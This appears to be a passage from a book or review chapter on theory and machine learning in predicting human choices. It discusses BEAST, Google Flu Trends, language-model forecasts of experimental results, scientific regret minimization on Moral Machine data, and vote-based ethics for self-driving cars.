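Training the online network first on artificial choices from BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) cut its typical error in predicting the students from 13.9 points to 11.7. As *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) describes BEAST, a simulated person values each gamble by adding together its expected value, the average of a few imagined outcomes and some random noise. The person draws the imagined outcomes in one of four ways: according to their actual probabilities, as if all were equally likely, by looking mainly at whether they are gains or losses, or pessimistically.

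Suppose a person chooses between a sure 30 and an 80 per cent chance of 40. The gamble's expected value is 32, which is 2 more than the sure option. If the person treats the gamble's two outcomes as equally likely and happens to imagine 40, 0 and 0, the average is 13.3, which is 16.7 less than the sure option. Combining the two differences puts the sure option ahead by 14.7, so the person takes it unless the noise reverses the order.

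*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 competition in which the best entries were based on BEAST. Twenty teams submitted models. Entrants received data on 210 problems and had to predict average choices in 60 more. The organisers published the results for those 60 only after the deadline.

The organisers reported each score as an equivalent number of observations. A score of 24 means you would have to watch about 24 people face a problem before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does.

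| Entry | Rank | Equivalent observations |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning with BEAST's predictions and features based on its mechanisms | 1 | 23.7 |
| Best model without machine learning, based on BEAST | 2 | 22.7 |
| The only entry that used no behavioural theory | 16 | 15.2 |

The difference between first and second place was not statistically significant, so the competition is better evidence for the value of theory than for the value of adding machine learning to it. The choice of theory mattered a great deal. On problems with known odds and no feedback, BEAST outscored the better of two versions of cumulative prospect theory by 15.2 to 7.2, even though prospect theory was designed for such problems. Plonsky and colleagues suspect that people don't fully believe or understand the odds that experimenters give them.

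Nobody could have tuned a model to the answers, but conditions hardly changed, because the 60 test problems came from the same range as the training problems and the participants came from the same two universities. The later journal version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), names the winning hybrid BEAST-GB. It reports that the model predicted large data sets better than neural networks trained on extensive data and generalised to unseen experimental settings. The article recommends starting from behavioural theory even when data are plentiful and the theory on its own does badly.

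Hsieh, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Logit neural-network utility*, built theory into a neural network. Some of its units respond to certain prizes and others to gains and losses around a reference point. On the competition data, the network predicted better than expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory. Its advantage over expected utility came mainly from gambles that mix gains and losses, whereas most recent studies favouring expected utility had used gambles with gains only. A researcher who tested both models on gains-only gambles might have found them about equally accurate.

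### Moving between groups of people

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, measured transfer more systematically. They collected data on 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. The participants had stated, for each of a set of two-prize lotteries, the sure payment they considered equally good. The researchers compared expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory with two flexible methods, a random forest and kernel regression, which predicts from similar lotteries in the training data.

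When the models were trained and tested within one group, both flexible methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The gains were small. On average, the error was 1.06 times the random forest's for prospect theory and 1.21 times for expected utility.

They then trained each model on one group and tested it on another, and calculated

normalised transfer error = error on the new group / lowest error that any of the methods achieves when fitted to that group

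A score of 1 means that the model lost no accuracy when applied to the new group. The middle 90 per cent of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The forest often transferred about as well as the theory, but its bad cases were much worse.

The flexible methods had trouble when the lotteries changed, and this was not because they had learned the peculiarities of one group of people. When Andrews and colleagues used only groups that had faced the same lotteries, the range of scores was nearly identical for all the methods.

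This is unsurprising because a random forest predicts by averaging answers in its training data. If no one in that data gave an answer above $50, the forest can't predict more than $50 for an even chance of $1,000. Prospect theory uses a formula that can be applied to prizes outside the data it was fitted to. With a weight of 0.4 on an even chance and a value that rises in proportion to money, it predicts $400, which may be wrong but is the right order of magnitude.

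One limit of this study is that a single cross-country paper supplied 30 of the 44 groups, though treating each paper as one unit gave similar results. The forecast intervals also rely on the next group resembling the earlier ones in the way those resemble each other. Wu (2026), a co-author, calls the evidence against the flexible methods "suggestive".

Together with the results on online workers, this suggests that a theory of choice helps much more when the problems change than when the people do. Its formula connects the gambles people have faced to ones they haven't, but it doesn't account for whether people are paying attention. BEAST's error also rose from 9.9 points to 15.9 when it was applied to online workers instead of students.

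### Google Flu Trends

The best-known failure outside the laboratory is Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008. It used people's Google searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the same figure from doctors' reports, but with a delay.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) examined the errors in Google Flu Trends. In February 2013, Flu Trends was predicting more than twice the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC reported. Its predictions were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Projecting forward from three-week-old CDC data would have been more accurate. The average error was 0.486 percentage points for Flu Trends and 0.311 for a model using older CDC figures.

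Part of the problem with Google Flu Trends was that its engineers had searched 50 million search terms for those that best matched only 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some match by chance, and others, such as searches about high school basketball, match because they peak in winter, as flu does. The engineers removed those seasonal terms by hand, but the first version still missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season.

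Many people blamed Google Flu Trends' later errors on news coverage, which can make healthy people search for flu. Lazer and colleagues thought this could not explain two years of errors, and that changes to Google's search engine were a more likely cause. Google had started to suggest related searches, and to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could increase flu-related searches even when flu itself had not increased.

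These changes were interventions, though nobody made them to test Flu Trends. Its developers had no model of why people search, so they could not have learned from the system that a redesigned page could make the estimates less accurate. The search data were still useful, because a model that combined Flu Trends with the older CDC figures had an average error of 0.232, lower than that of either source alone.

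### Forecasting the effects of experiments

The failure of Flu Trends fits the view that predictions without an explanation break down under intervention. The strongest evidence against that view comes from language models.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The experiments measured 476 treatment effects, such as how far a message changed people's opinions, in 105,165 participants. They asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to respond as a range of Americans would after reading each text. Their forecast of each effect was the difference in its responses between conditions.

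GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. Memorisation can't fully explain this accuracy, because the correlation was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, which couldn't have been in the training data. Nobody gave GPT-4 a theory of persuasion or told it which mechanism to simulate.

A correlation doesn't show whether forecasts are the right size. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the forecasts are 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is perfect, though every forecast is four times too large. GPT-4 tended to overestimate effects. The correlation was also lower in nine large studies that each compared many treatments. A forecaster can do well across many experiments just by knowing which topics people have fixed views on, but that doesn't help someone choose the best of twenty messages for the same campaign.

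Later work has applied similar methods to strategic games, in which each player's best choice depends on what the other does. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, trained a neural network on over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games. The network predicted people's choices better than leading theories did.

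In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) tried to predict behaviour in games without first collecting data on them. They built language-model agents using human choices from a few related games and instructions based on theories of how people reason in games. In a random sample of 1,500 new games, the agents predicted people's first moves better than game-theoretic equilibria, a standard cognitive model and the same language model without the instructions. Adding theory therefore made the language model more useful, as adding BEAST had done for machine learning.

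These results count against a strong form of the claim that only explanations let us answer what-if questions. On Woodward's account, an explanation must let us answer such questions, but GPT-4's forecasts can do so without being explanations. A campaign manager can use a forecast to judge whether a leaflet will work without learning anything more about why leaflets work.

GPT-4 may have learned something about why people change their minds, since its training text includes many explanations of this. But the correlation is no evidence that it did, because a system that had learned only which kinds of message tend to work would also forecast well.

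A better reply is that these interventions may not have been very new to the model. A price rise is unlike anything in the training data of a model trained on grocery receipts from a period of stable prices. But another short message shown to Americans in a survey is close to an ordinary held-out case for a model trained on text about thousands of survey experiments. Whether an intervention counts as a change of conditions depends on the model's training data, and nobody outside the company that built a language model knows exactly what that data included.

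Explanations may still be useful where an intervention has no close precedent, or where people need to know beforehand when to stop trusting a forecast. Someone who knew that searches depend partly on what the search page suggests would have expected Flu Trends to become less accurate when the page changed. A fair test for language models would use treatments unlike any in the published literature and compare the models' forecasts with those of a theory whose parameters the researchers had fixed in advance. The reframed coin flip, where loss aversion and curved utility predict different choices, is too well known to use, but experimenters could devise new problems where the two predictions also differ.

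## Using an accurate model to find a better explanation

Someone had to think of the reframed coin flip before it could separate loss aversion from curved utility. A flexible model can help when nobody has thought of the right problem yet, because comparing its predictions with a theory's shows where the theory goes wrong.

Agrawal and colleagues turned this comparison into a procedure, which they call scientific regret minimization, and tried it on the Moral Machine data. In machine learning, regret is the difference between how well a system did and how well it could have done. By analogy, a theory of behaviour should lose marks only for choices that someone could have predicted. The procedure has six steps:

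1. Train a flexible model, such as a neural network, on a large set of choices.
2. Fit a simple choice model to the same choices.
3. List the cases where the two models' predictions differ most.
4. Work out what those cases have in common, and add it to the choice model as a named feature.
5. Refit the choice model and repeat until it predicts about as well as the network.
6. Run a new experiment to check that the new features describe people and not quirks of the data set.

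Statisticians have long improved models by studying their largest errors, or residuals, normally measured against the data. Agrawal and colleagues instead measure the errors against the network's predictions, and a short derivation shows when this works better.

### Why compare with the network

Let f(x) be the share of players who would save the left side in dilemma x if everyone answered it. Nobody can observe f(x). The data contain only y, the share among the players who happened to see that dilemma:

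y = f(x) + ε

Here ε is noise, which averages zero and has variance σ². If g(x) is the choice model's prediction, its actual mistake is the true residual, f − g. The raw residual, y − g, is the true residual plus the noise. Squaring it gives (f − g)² + 2ε(f − g) + ε², and the middle term averages out to zero because the noise has nothing to do with the model's mistake. That leaves

average (y − g)² = average (f − g)² + σ²

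Now let f̂(x) be the network's prediction. The smoothed residual, f̂ − g, contains the network's own error, f̂ − f, in place of the noise:

average (f̂ − g)² = average (f − g)² + 2 × average (f − g)(f̂ − f) + average (f̂ − f)²

The smoothed residual is the better guide when its extra terms come to less than the noise variance:

2 × average (f − g)(f̂ − f) + average (f̂ − f)² < σ²

If the network's errors are unrelated to the choice model's mistakes, the first term is zero. The network's mean squared error then only has to be smaller than the noise variance.

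Suppose the choice model is typically 10 percentage points off, so the true residuals have a mean square of 0.01. If twenty players answer each dilemma and split about evenly, the noise variance is 0.25 / 20 = 0.0125, which is a standard deviation of about 11 points. A network that is typically 3 points off has a mean squared error of only 0.0009. The correlation with the true residuals is then √(0.01 / 0.0225) ≈ 0.67 for the raw residuals, which use the observed choices, and √(0.01 / 0.0109) ≈ 0.96 for the smoothed ones, which use the network's predictions. With 2,000 players per dilemma, the noise would shrink to about one point and the raw residuals would be more accurate.

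Noise is more of a problem because researchers usually look only at the largest residuals. Among a thousand dilemmas with twenty players each, at least one will probably be more than 35 points off by chance alone, so it will appear near the top of the list even if the choice model predicted it perfectly.

A network that simply copied the choice model would satisfy the inequality, because the left side would be negative, but every smoothed residual would be zero and the researcher would learn nothing. Agrawal and colleagues can't check the inequality directly, since it contains f. Instead, they treat the data set as large enough once the network predicts held-out choices better than the choice model does, which also rules out a network that copies the choice model. They tested the argument on artificial data from a known curve with added noise. Once the network's error fell below the noise,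 the smoothed residuals tracked the true ones more closely than the raw residuals did.

The method also needs the network's probabilities to be about right, not just on the correct side of 50 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues plotted the recorded share for each dilemma against the network's prediction and found a line with a slope of 1.003 and an intercept of 0.001, very close to the 1 and 0 that perfect calibration would give.

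### The largest errors in the Moral Machine data

The difference between the two kinds of residual mattered in practice. The table lists three dilemmas in which players had to choose between killing people and killing pets, with the share who chose to kill the people.

| Dilemma | Players | Recorded | Hybrid model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people against a dog and three cats | 649 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 16.8% |
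| Old woman and pregnant woman crossing illegally, against a dog and a cat crossing legally | 924 | 5.1% | 59.1% | 25.8% |
| Person crossing illegally, against a pet crossing legally | 2,541 | 30.1% | 69.9% | 27.2% |

Among the dilemmas that at least a hundred people answered, the one with 649 players has the largest raw residual. If the recorded figure is correct, nearly everyone preferred to run over a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive. Agrawal and colleagues looked up 44 similar dilemmas, with the same kinds of people, equal numbers on both sides and no crossing signal. Between 11.3 and 25.5 per cent of players killed the people in those, so the choice model's prediction was reasonable, unlike the recorded figure.

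They call this noise, but it can't be the sampling noise in the derivation. If the true share were 17 per cent, the share among 649 independent players would rarely differ from it by more than about four percentage points. Something else must have gone wrong, perhaps in how the game recorded the answers. The network also gives some protection against such errors, because it bases its prediction on many similar dilemmas.

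The choice model is wrong about the dilemma with the two women, but the data make its error look larger than it is. In twelve of thirteen similar dilemmas, between 14.7 and 35.8 per cent of players killed the people. The network's prediction of 25.8 per cent is within that range, while the recorded 5.1 per cent is well below it.

The third dilemma has the largest smoothed residual, and here the network and the data agree. The preliminary study by Agrawal and colleagues describes a similar case in more detail. A pregnant woman is crossing illegally in the car's path, and a cat is crossing legally on the other side. About 78 per cent of players saved the woman and the network predicted 80 per cent, but the choice model predicted 41 per cent. The choice model penalises saving her twice, because she is crossing illegally and the car has to swerve, and together the penalties outweigh the difference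 in utility between a woman and a cat. The model applies the same penalty for crossing illegally whether the alternative is a cat or another woman, but most players evidently thought that a person should be saved before a cat even if she is crossing illegally.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a rule that favours the human side whenever a dilemma is between humans and animals. Dilemmas between old and young people came further down the list. When the choice was between a man and a boy, 89 per cent of players saved the boy, but the choice model had predicted only 58 per cent. The researchers added a rule for age as well.

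### Four rounds of revision

These two contrasts, humans against animals and old against young, are among six that the game's designers built into it. The others are more lives against fewer, male against female, fit against fat, and high status against low. In the first round, Agrawal and colleagues added all six to the Hybrid model. In the second, they added contrasts the designers had not deliberately varied, such as pregnant women against other people, and split old against young into finer comparisons. In the third and fourth, they combined the contrasts with the crossing signal and the car's position, so that, for example, crossing illegally could count less against an animal than against a human.

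| Model | Accuracy | AUC | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.756 | 0.814 | 1.052 |
| Round 1: six contrasts | 0.760 | 0.823 | 1.021 |
| Round 2: more and finer contrasts | 0.764 | 0.825 | 1.019 |
| Round 3: two-way combinations | 0.764 | 0.829 | 1.003 |
| Round 4: three-way combinations | 0.768 | 0.830 | 0.999 |
| Neural network | 0.768 | 0.833 | 0.999 |

The gains in accuracy are small, but the Hybrid model started only 1.2 points behind the network. Most of the improvement in AIC came in the first round.

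A more conventional method did much worse. Agrawal and colleagues started with 1,562 features, including every two-way and three-way combination of the original inputs, and repeatedly discarded those that made no reliable difference. After fourteen rounds, 181 features remained and the AIC was 1.040, worse than scientific regret minimization had achieved after one round. This method could not find contrasts such as humans against animals, which depend on all twenty character types at once. The network seems to have learned these contrasts from the original inputs, since supplying them as extra inputs improved its predictions on small samples but not on large ones.

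If the researchers had relied on the raw residuals, they would have kept returning to the same bad data. The dilemma with 649 players was still at the top of the list of raw residuals in the last round. Just below it was a dilemma in which almost none of the 1,124 players had killed the left side, although the network predicted that 44 per cent would.

Agrawal and colleagues describe the final model as entirely interpretable, which is true in the sense that every weight has a label. But it has 211 weights, compared with 22 in the Hybrid model, and a single weight can be misleading when read alone. A man has a utility of 0.339 and a dog 0.333. This doesn't mean players valued them equally, because the preference for people is now mostly in the separate rule for humans against animals. Calculating the model's value for a man requires adding several terms, and which ones apply depends on who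 is on the other side of the road.

### Three experiments

Anyone who searches a data set for patterns will find some that exist only in that data set. Agrawal and colleagues therefore took three of their patterns and registered predictions about them before collecting new data. They recruited 2,086 people on Mechanical Turk, planning to keep 1,956 after excluding those who failed attention checks. Each person judged 28 dilemmas, 14 of which tested the predictions.

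| Pattern | Judgements per dilemma | Predicted differences that appeared | Predicted absences of a difference that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals against dogs | 326 | 18 of 18 | none predicted |
| Children crossing illegally | 489 | 3 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| No crossing signal | 326 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The first pattern emerged because the rule favouring humans over animals made the model's predictions worse when the human was a criminal. In the experiment, 63 to 78 per cent of people saved a criminal rather than a dog, depending on the signal and the position of the car, while 79 to 91 per cent saved a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that people partly exclude criminals from the protection they give to humans.

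The experiment alone doesn't show that people treat criminals as a special exception. If people simply value criminals less than other humans, a plain sum of utilities also predicts that fewer will save the criminal. The argument for an exception rests on the modelling, in which the model still needed a special exception for criminals even though they already had their own low utility.

The second pattern is one that no sum of utilities can produce. Compare a dilemma between a girl and an old woman with one where an adult woman stands beside each of them. The two extra women cancel out:

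(u_girl + u_woman) − (u_old woman + u_woman) = u_girl − u_old woman

In the game, players treated the two dilemmas alike unless the child's side was crossing illegally. In that case, about 64 to 72 per cent saved a child who was alone, but only 52 to 61 per cent saved the child's side if it also included an adult. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that players excused children, who may not understand that they are breaking the law, but did not excuse the adults with them.

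Two of the twelve predictions failed. For girls in the car's path who were crossing illegally, the predicted difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). For boys in the car's path who were crossing legally, a difference appeared where none was predicted (p = 0.013). The paper's text also describes the same effect as in the game, but the percentages in its supplement show the opposite, with 71 per cent saving a boy accompanied by an adult and 64 per cent saving a boy alone when they crossed illegally. Swapped column headings would explain this. The significance tests cannot show which version is correct because they detect a difference in either direction.

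The third pattern concerns crossings without a signal, where nobody can tell whether a pedestrian is breaking the law. Some dilemmas pitted a woman against a man, or an athlete against a large person. When the car was heading for the woman or the athlete, players' choices fell about midway between those for legal and illegal crossings, as one might expect. When it was heading for the man or the large person, players treated that person almost like someone crossing illegally. In the experiment, 14 per cent saved a man in the car's path when there was no signal, compared with an average of 25 per cent across the legal and illegal cases. For a woman, the figures were 55 and 50 per cent.

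Agrawal and colleagues conjecture that people engage in motivated reasoning, interpreting the ambiguity in favour of whoever they would rather save. The asymmetry recurred in the experiment, but the experiment didn't test whether motivated reasoning causes it. Even "splitting the difference" could mean that each person was unsure about the pedestrian, or that half of them assumed the crossing was legal and half assumed it was not. Asking people what they had assumed would be a first step towards distinguishing these explanations.

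The effects for criminals and for missing signals were smaller in the experiment than in the game. Criminals trailed other people by 9 to 24 percentage points in the experiment and by 22 to 35 in the game. This is unsurprising because the participants and procedures differed, but it means that the model's weights may not generalise even where its principles do.

### What the researchers supplied

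Agrawal and colleagues had to recognise and name the features themselves. They see some advantage in this, because a person can connect a new feature to earlier research and reject one that makes no psychological sense. They mention models for reading medical images that had picked up information specific to the hospital, which a person reviewing the features could have rejected.

The Moral Machine was an unusually easy case for finding a better explanation this way. The largest errors pointed to two contrasts, and the researchers could add the other four because the game's design already contained them. A researcher with a million grocery receipts has no ready-made list of contrasts. Two researchers might also look at the same errors and name different features, either of which would bring the explanatory model's predictions into line with the accurate model's.

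The form of the choice model was also fixed in advance, with every feature entering as another term in a sum. With enough terms, a sum can imitate a process that involves no adding, such as first checking whether one side is all animals and, if it is, ignoring everything else. Agrawal and colleagues accept that the form they assumed may be wrong and leave finding the right one to future work.

Matching the network also means less when the network fails to capture something about people's behaviour. The Moral Machine network makes the same prediction for every player who faces a given dilemma, so regret minimization against it could not reveal that, for example, some players follow rules and others count lives.

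### Networks with readable parts

One way to assume less about a theory's form is to put small neural networks inside it, as Peterson and colleagues did for gambles. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) did this for learning in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*. Standard models of reward learning resemble the Rescorla–Wagner model, in which a single number summarises everything a person has experienced with a slot machine, so two people with very different runs of wins and losses should behave identically if their numbers agree.

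Eckstein and colleagues kept the overall structure of such a model but let neural networks learn the most general form of each component. They then tested which components were necessary and which were sufficient to predict a large set of human choices. The successful models had separate, flexible memory variables that could keep a detailed record of the past. This counts against all models that update a single reward prediction step by step.

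*Interpretable Hybrid Neural-Cognitive Models Discover Cognitive Strategies Underlying Flexible Reversal Learning* applies a similar approach to people and other primates in tasks where the best option changes without warning. The most accurate model replaced the usual rule for updating values with a neural network that also received information about the context.

Replacing individual parts of a theory with neural networks, instead of using one large network, lets a researcher tell which part of the theory is at fault. Someone still has to work out what the replacement network computes before it can become part of a new theory.

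### Borrowing a reference model

Most psychology experiments are far too small to train a network that beats a choice model. Binz and colleagues suggested using Centaur as the reference instead, and tried this on an experiment in which fewer than a hundred participants chose between two products. Four experts had either approved or rejected each product. Participants knew that when an expert rated the two products differently, the best expert was right 90 per cent of the time, and the others 80, 70 and 60 per cent.

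The original study had considered three strategies. People might weight each approval by the expert's reliability, count all approvals equally, or follow the most reliable expert whose ratings of the two products differ. The last strategy, called take-the-best, gives the same choices as adding up the approvals with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, because each weight is larger than all the later ones together.

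Binz and colleagues first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning, to explain the participants' behaviour. One of its suggestions was that people count approvals and use the best expert only to break ties. This rule predicted choices better than the original three strategies, with an AIC of 181.7, but Centaur scored 72.5. The team then examined the ten choices on which Centaur's lead was greatest. These involved people choosing a product with fewer approvals but one from a more reliable expert, which a strict tie-breaking rule forbids. So they replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two strategies:

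weights = σ × (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − σ) × (1, 1, 1, 1)

Here σ is a number between 0 and 1 that differs from person to person. Suppose only the best expert approves product A, while the second and third experts approve product B. With σ = 0.5, A scores 1 and B scores 0.75 + 0.625 = 1.375, so the person will probably choose B. With σ = 0.9, A still scores 1 but B scores 0.55 + 0.325 = 0.875, so the person will probably choose A. The new model's AIC was 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

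Binz and colleagues take this as evidence that people combine simple strategies instead of weighing up all the experts, but the blended formula is also a weighted sum of all four ratings. Someone who gave the experts weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, without ever counting approvals or looking for the best expert, would behave exactly like a person who blended the two strategies with σ = 0.5. The result shows that fixed weights equal to the experts' reliabilities fit badly, and that people differ in how steeply they discount the weaker experts. More choices of this kind couldn't distinguish the two descriptions, but a record of which ratings people looked at, and in what order, might.

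Researchers who use Centaur in this way don't need to collect a large data set, but the method has drawbacks. The Moral Machine network had the same inputs as the choice model, whereas Centaur is also given the person's earlier choices, so some of its advantage may come from habits that a model of a single choice can't capture. Centaur had also trained on other people doing the same task, though not on these participants. Since its predictions are less dependable outside the kinds of experiment it trained on, it may be a poor guide in the experiments where researchers know least.

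### Programs written by language models

A language model can also find what the errors have in common. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) say in *Automated scientific minimization of regret* that researchers have so far done this by the "method of staring". Their system used the same product choices. It listed the choices that Centaur predicted clearly better than the current theory, and gave them to a language model, Qwen3, together with the theory written as a short computer program. Qwen3 rewrote the program, the system refitted it, and the cycle ran five times.

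The team ran this ten times from each of the three original strategies. The final programs had an average AIC of 80.7, with a standard deviation of 17, and the best scored 71.7. Many of the programs gave extra weight to the best expert, much as the hand-made model does.

Binz and colleagues fitted and scored these programs on the same participants whose choices had guided the revisions. AIC penalises a program for its parameters but not for the number of programs tried, so the best of thirty will look better than it should. The earlier, hand-made version has a milder form of the same problem. Agrawal and colleagues had tested their new model in a fresh experiment, but neither of these studies did so.

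Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, did without a reference model. Their system, DisCo, uses a language model to write candidate theories as programs, keeps those that score best and generates new variations on them, for 200 candidates in each run. They scored the final programs by BIC on participants not used in the search. BIC resembles AIC but usually penalises extra parameters more, and lower scores are better.

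| Task | Standard model | Search starting from a standard model | Search starting from almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task | 255.2 | 221.3 | 240.5 |
| Learning when the best option changes | 76.1 | 74.5 | 70.6 |
| Recognising words seen earlier | 61.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |

Starting the search from an established theory improved the result in the two-step task but worsened it in the other two.

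A program can also score well for the wrong reasons, such as using the very choice it is supposed to predict. Kwon and colleagues therefore check that every candidate gives the same answer each time it runs and uses neither that choice nor anything that happens afterwards. They also remove parameters that duplicate one another or hardly vary between people. In one comparison on the two-step task, the average BIC, where lower is better, was 221 with both safeguards and 158 with neither. However, 17.8 per cent of the programs accepted without the safeguards gave inconsistent answers, and 2.5 per cent used the participant's actual choice. Their scores also varied widely between runs.

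Evidence other than people's choices helped show which programs were sensible. With the safeguards, the programs regularly contained a parameter for how much a person plans ahead, and it was lower in older people and higher in those with higher IQ scores, as earlier research had found. In one run without the check for cheating, the BIC improved to 173, but this pattern disappeared, and people with higher IQs appeared to choose less consistently instead of more.

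Some of the programs suggest new experiments. In the standard account of the second task, people learn at different speeds from good and bad surprises. In DisCo's best program, people learn at one speed but gradually forget the value of options they haven't chosen recently. If that is right, the longer people have ignored an option, the longer they should take to switch to it when it becomes good. An experimenter could test this by varying how long each option stays unattractive.

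### Explanations in words

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, wanted a model to explain people's choices in plain language while predicting them. They used a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and the choices13k gambles. In one problem, people choose between a sure $27 and a gamble that pays $25 nine times out of ten and $92 otherwise. For each problem the model writes twelve answers, each consisting of some reasoning followed by a prediction of how many people will choose each option. An answer earns

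reward = 1 − |predicted share − actual share|

plus a small bonus for the right format. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. About 71 per cent of people take the gamble in the example, so an answer that predicts 60 per cent earns 0.89 before the bonus. Nobody grades the reasoning, but reasoning that leads to better predictions becomes more common.

On 1,462 new problems, the model's typical error was about 12 percentage points, the same as for two versions trained to predict without reasoning. Peterson and colleagues' mixture of theories has a typical error of about 11 points. After training, the model's reasoning was mostly a calculation of each option's average payoff, followed by a mention of risk aversion, loss aversion or people's liking for certainty.

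Zhu and colleagues also replaced the human choices with those of an imaginary person who always takes the option with the higher average payoff. The model's reasoning soon focused on average payoffs, so it does respond to the data. But it still occasionally mentioned risk aversion, which had played no part in these choices. The researchers suspect this happened because the prompt still implied that the choices were human.

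They also found that average payoffs and risk aversion each accounted for roughly a third of the mechanisms in the model's reasoning about real people, and inferred that theorists should pay more attention to rational accounts of choice. This inference goes too far, because how often a mechanism appears in the model's reasoning doesn't measure how often it operates in people. Calculating the average payoff, for example, is a sensible first step for anyone predicting a choice between gambles, whether or not the people choosing do it.

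Wang uses this line of work to illustrate the four parts of the standard for decision explanation:

- Say what the explanation is about. It could be a preference, a rule, the information people attend to, a mental process, an influence such as time pressure, or a difference between groups of people.
- Rule out weaker rivals, such as a system that repeats familiar terms from psychology textbooks.
- Collect evidence suited to the target, such as eye movements for a claim about attention.
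- Limit the claim to the task, the people and the level of analysis that the evidence covers.

Judged this way, the gambling model has been shown to predict well and give plausible rationales. Its reasoning includes several mechanisms at once, so it isn't clear which of them a test should target. Zhu and colleagues swapped the reasoning of the trained and untrained models and concluded that better reasoning contributes to better predictions. That is evidence about how the language model reaches its answer, but Wang points out that a model's reasoning can accurately describe its own calculations without describing what goes on in people. The test with the imaginary person comes closest to meeting the standard, since the researchers knew the true mechanism. In that test, the reasoning was mostly right but included a cause that did not exist.

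The standard is demanding, and Wang does not expect every study to rule out every rival explanation. It applies equally to explanations that people write. Agrawal and colleagues explain the result for children by people's beliefs about who can be responsible for breaking the law, and their experiment rules out any theory that simply adds up utilities. But they didn't measure those beliefs. They could have told players that the child had just learned the rules of the road and checked whether players became less forgiving.

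Zhu and colleagues also expect their method to bring out theories already present in the language model's training text rather than invent new ones. A model trained before Kahneman and Tversky's work would probably not have arrived at prospect theory this way. The largest disagreements between a theory and an accurate predictor can point to patterns that nobody has named. A language model may be more useful for suggesting names for these patterns, provided someone then runs the experiment.

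## Using models of moral judgement to design machines

Agrawal and colleagues used the Moral Machine data to work out why people choose as they do, while other researchers have used it to propose how self-driving cars should choose. Someone has to program the cars to make these choices, but philosophers have argued for centuries without agreeing on the right principles. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) therefore suggests that machines should act on people's combined opinions.

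### A vote among models of voters

Their system has four steps:

1. Ask many people to compare pairs of outcomes. Here the data were 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices by 1,303,778 players.
2. Fit a separate choice model to each player's answers.
3. Average the weights of all these models to get a single model.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, apply a voting rule to the averaged model's predictions.

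Each player's model gets the value v of an outcome by adding up weighted features, as Agrawal and colleagues' choice models do. It has 23 features, and a slightly different formula gives the probability that the player prefers outcome x to outcome z:

P(x over z) = Φ(v_x − v_z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives 69 per cent when x is worth 0.5 more and 84 per cent when x is worth 1 more.

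The third step is needed because a car would have no time to consult 1.3 million models. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, with a single averaged model of this kind, all the common voting rules accept the option with the highest average value. The car therefore only needs to add up 23 weighted numbers for each option. The system is meant for cases where the car cannot avoid the accident and the law does not settle what to do.

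The averaged model picked the same option as a vote among the models of the individual players in 98.2 per cent of 3,000 test dilemmas with two options, and in 95.1 per cent of dilemmas with ten. Averaging therefore loses little, but the test compares one set of predictions with another, so it doesn't show that the players would agree with the car.

Noothigattu and colleagues couldn't test that directly, because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would decide together, so they ran simulations with invented voters whose preferences they knew. The learned models picked the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4 per cent with 100. Moral Machine players made only about 14 each. Later work improved the predictions by assuming all voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that each model also learns from other people's answers. A similar system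 for a food charity in Pittsburgh used a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many made up to 100 comparisons, and the models predicted about 90 per cent of their choices.

Averaging weights can also produce odd results. Suppose 60 per cent of voters give the younger of two people an advantage of 0.5, and the other 40 per cent give the older one an advantage of 1. The average is

0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1

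so the car saves the older person, although most voters would usually save the younger one. The minority wins because its members answer more consistently, which is not obviously a reason to give them more influence. If both groups had an advantage of 1, the average would be +0.2. The car would then save the younger person every time, and the 40 per cent would have no influence on these dilemmas at all. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse the fairness of this kind of averaging when everyone within a group has the same preferences. They argue that the problems do not simply disappear when preferences within groups vary.

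### Priorities for kidney patients

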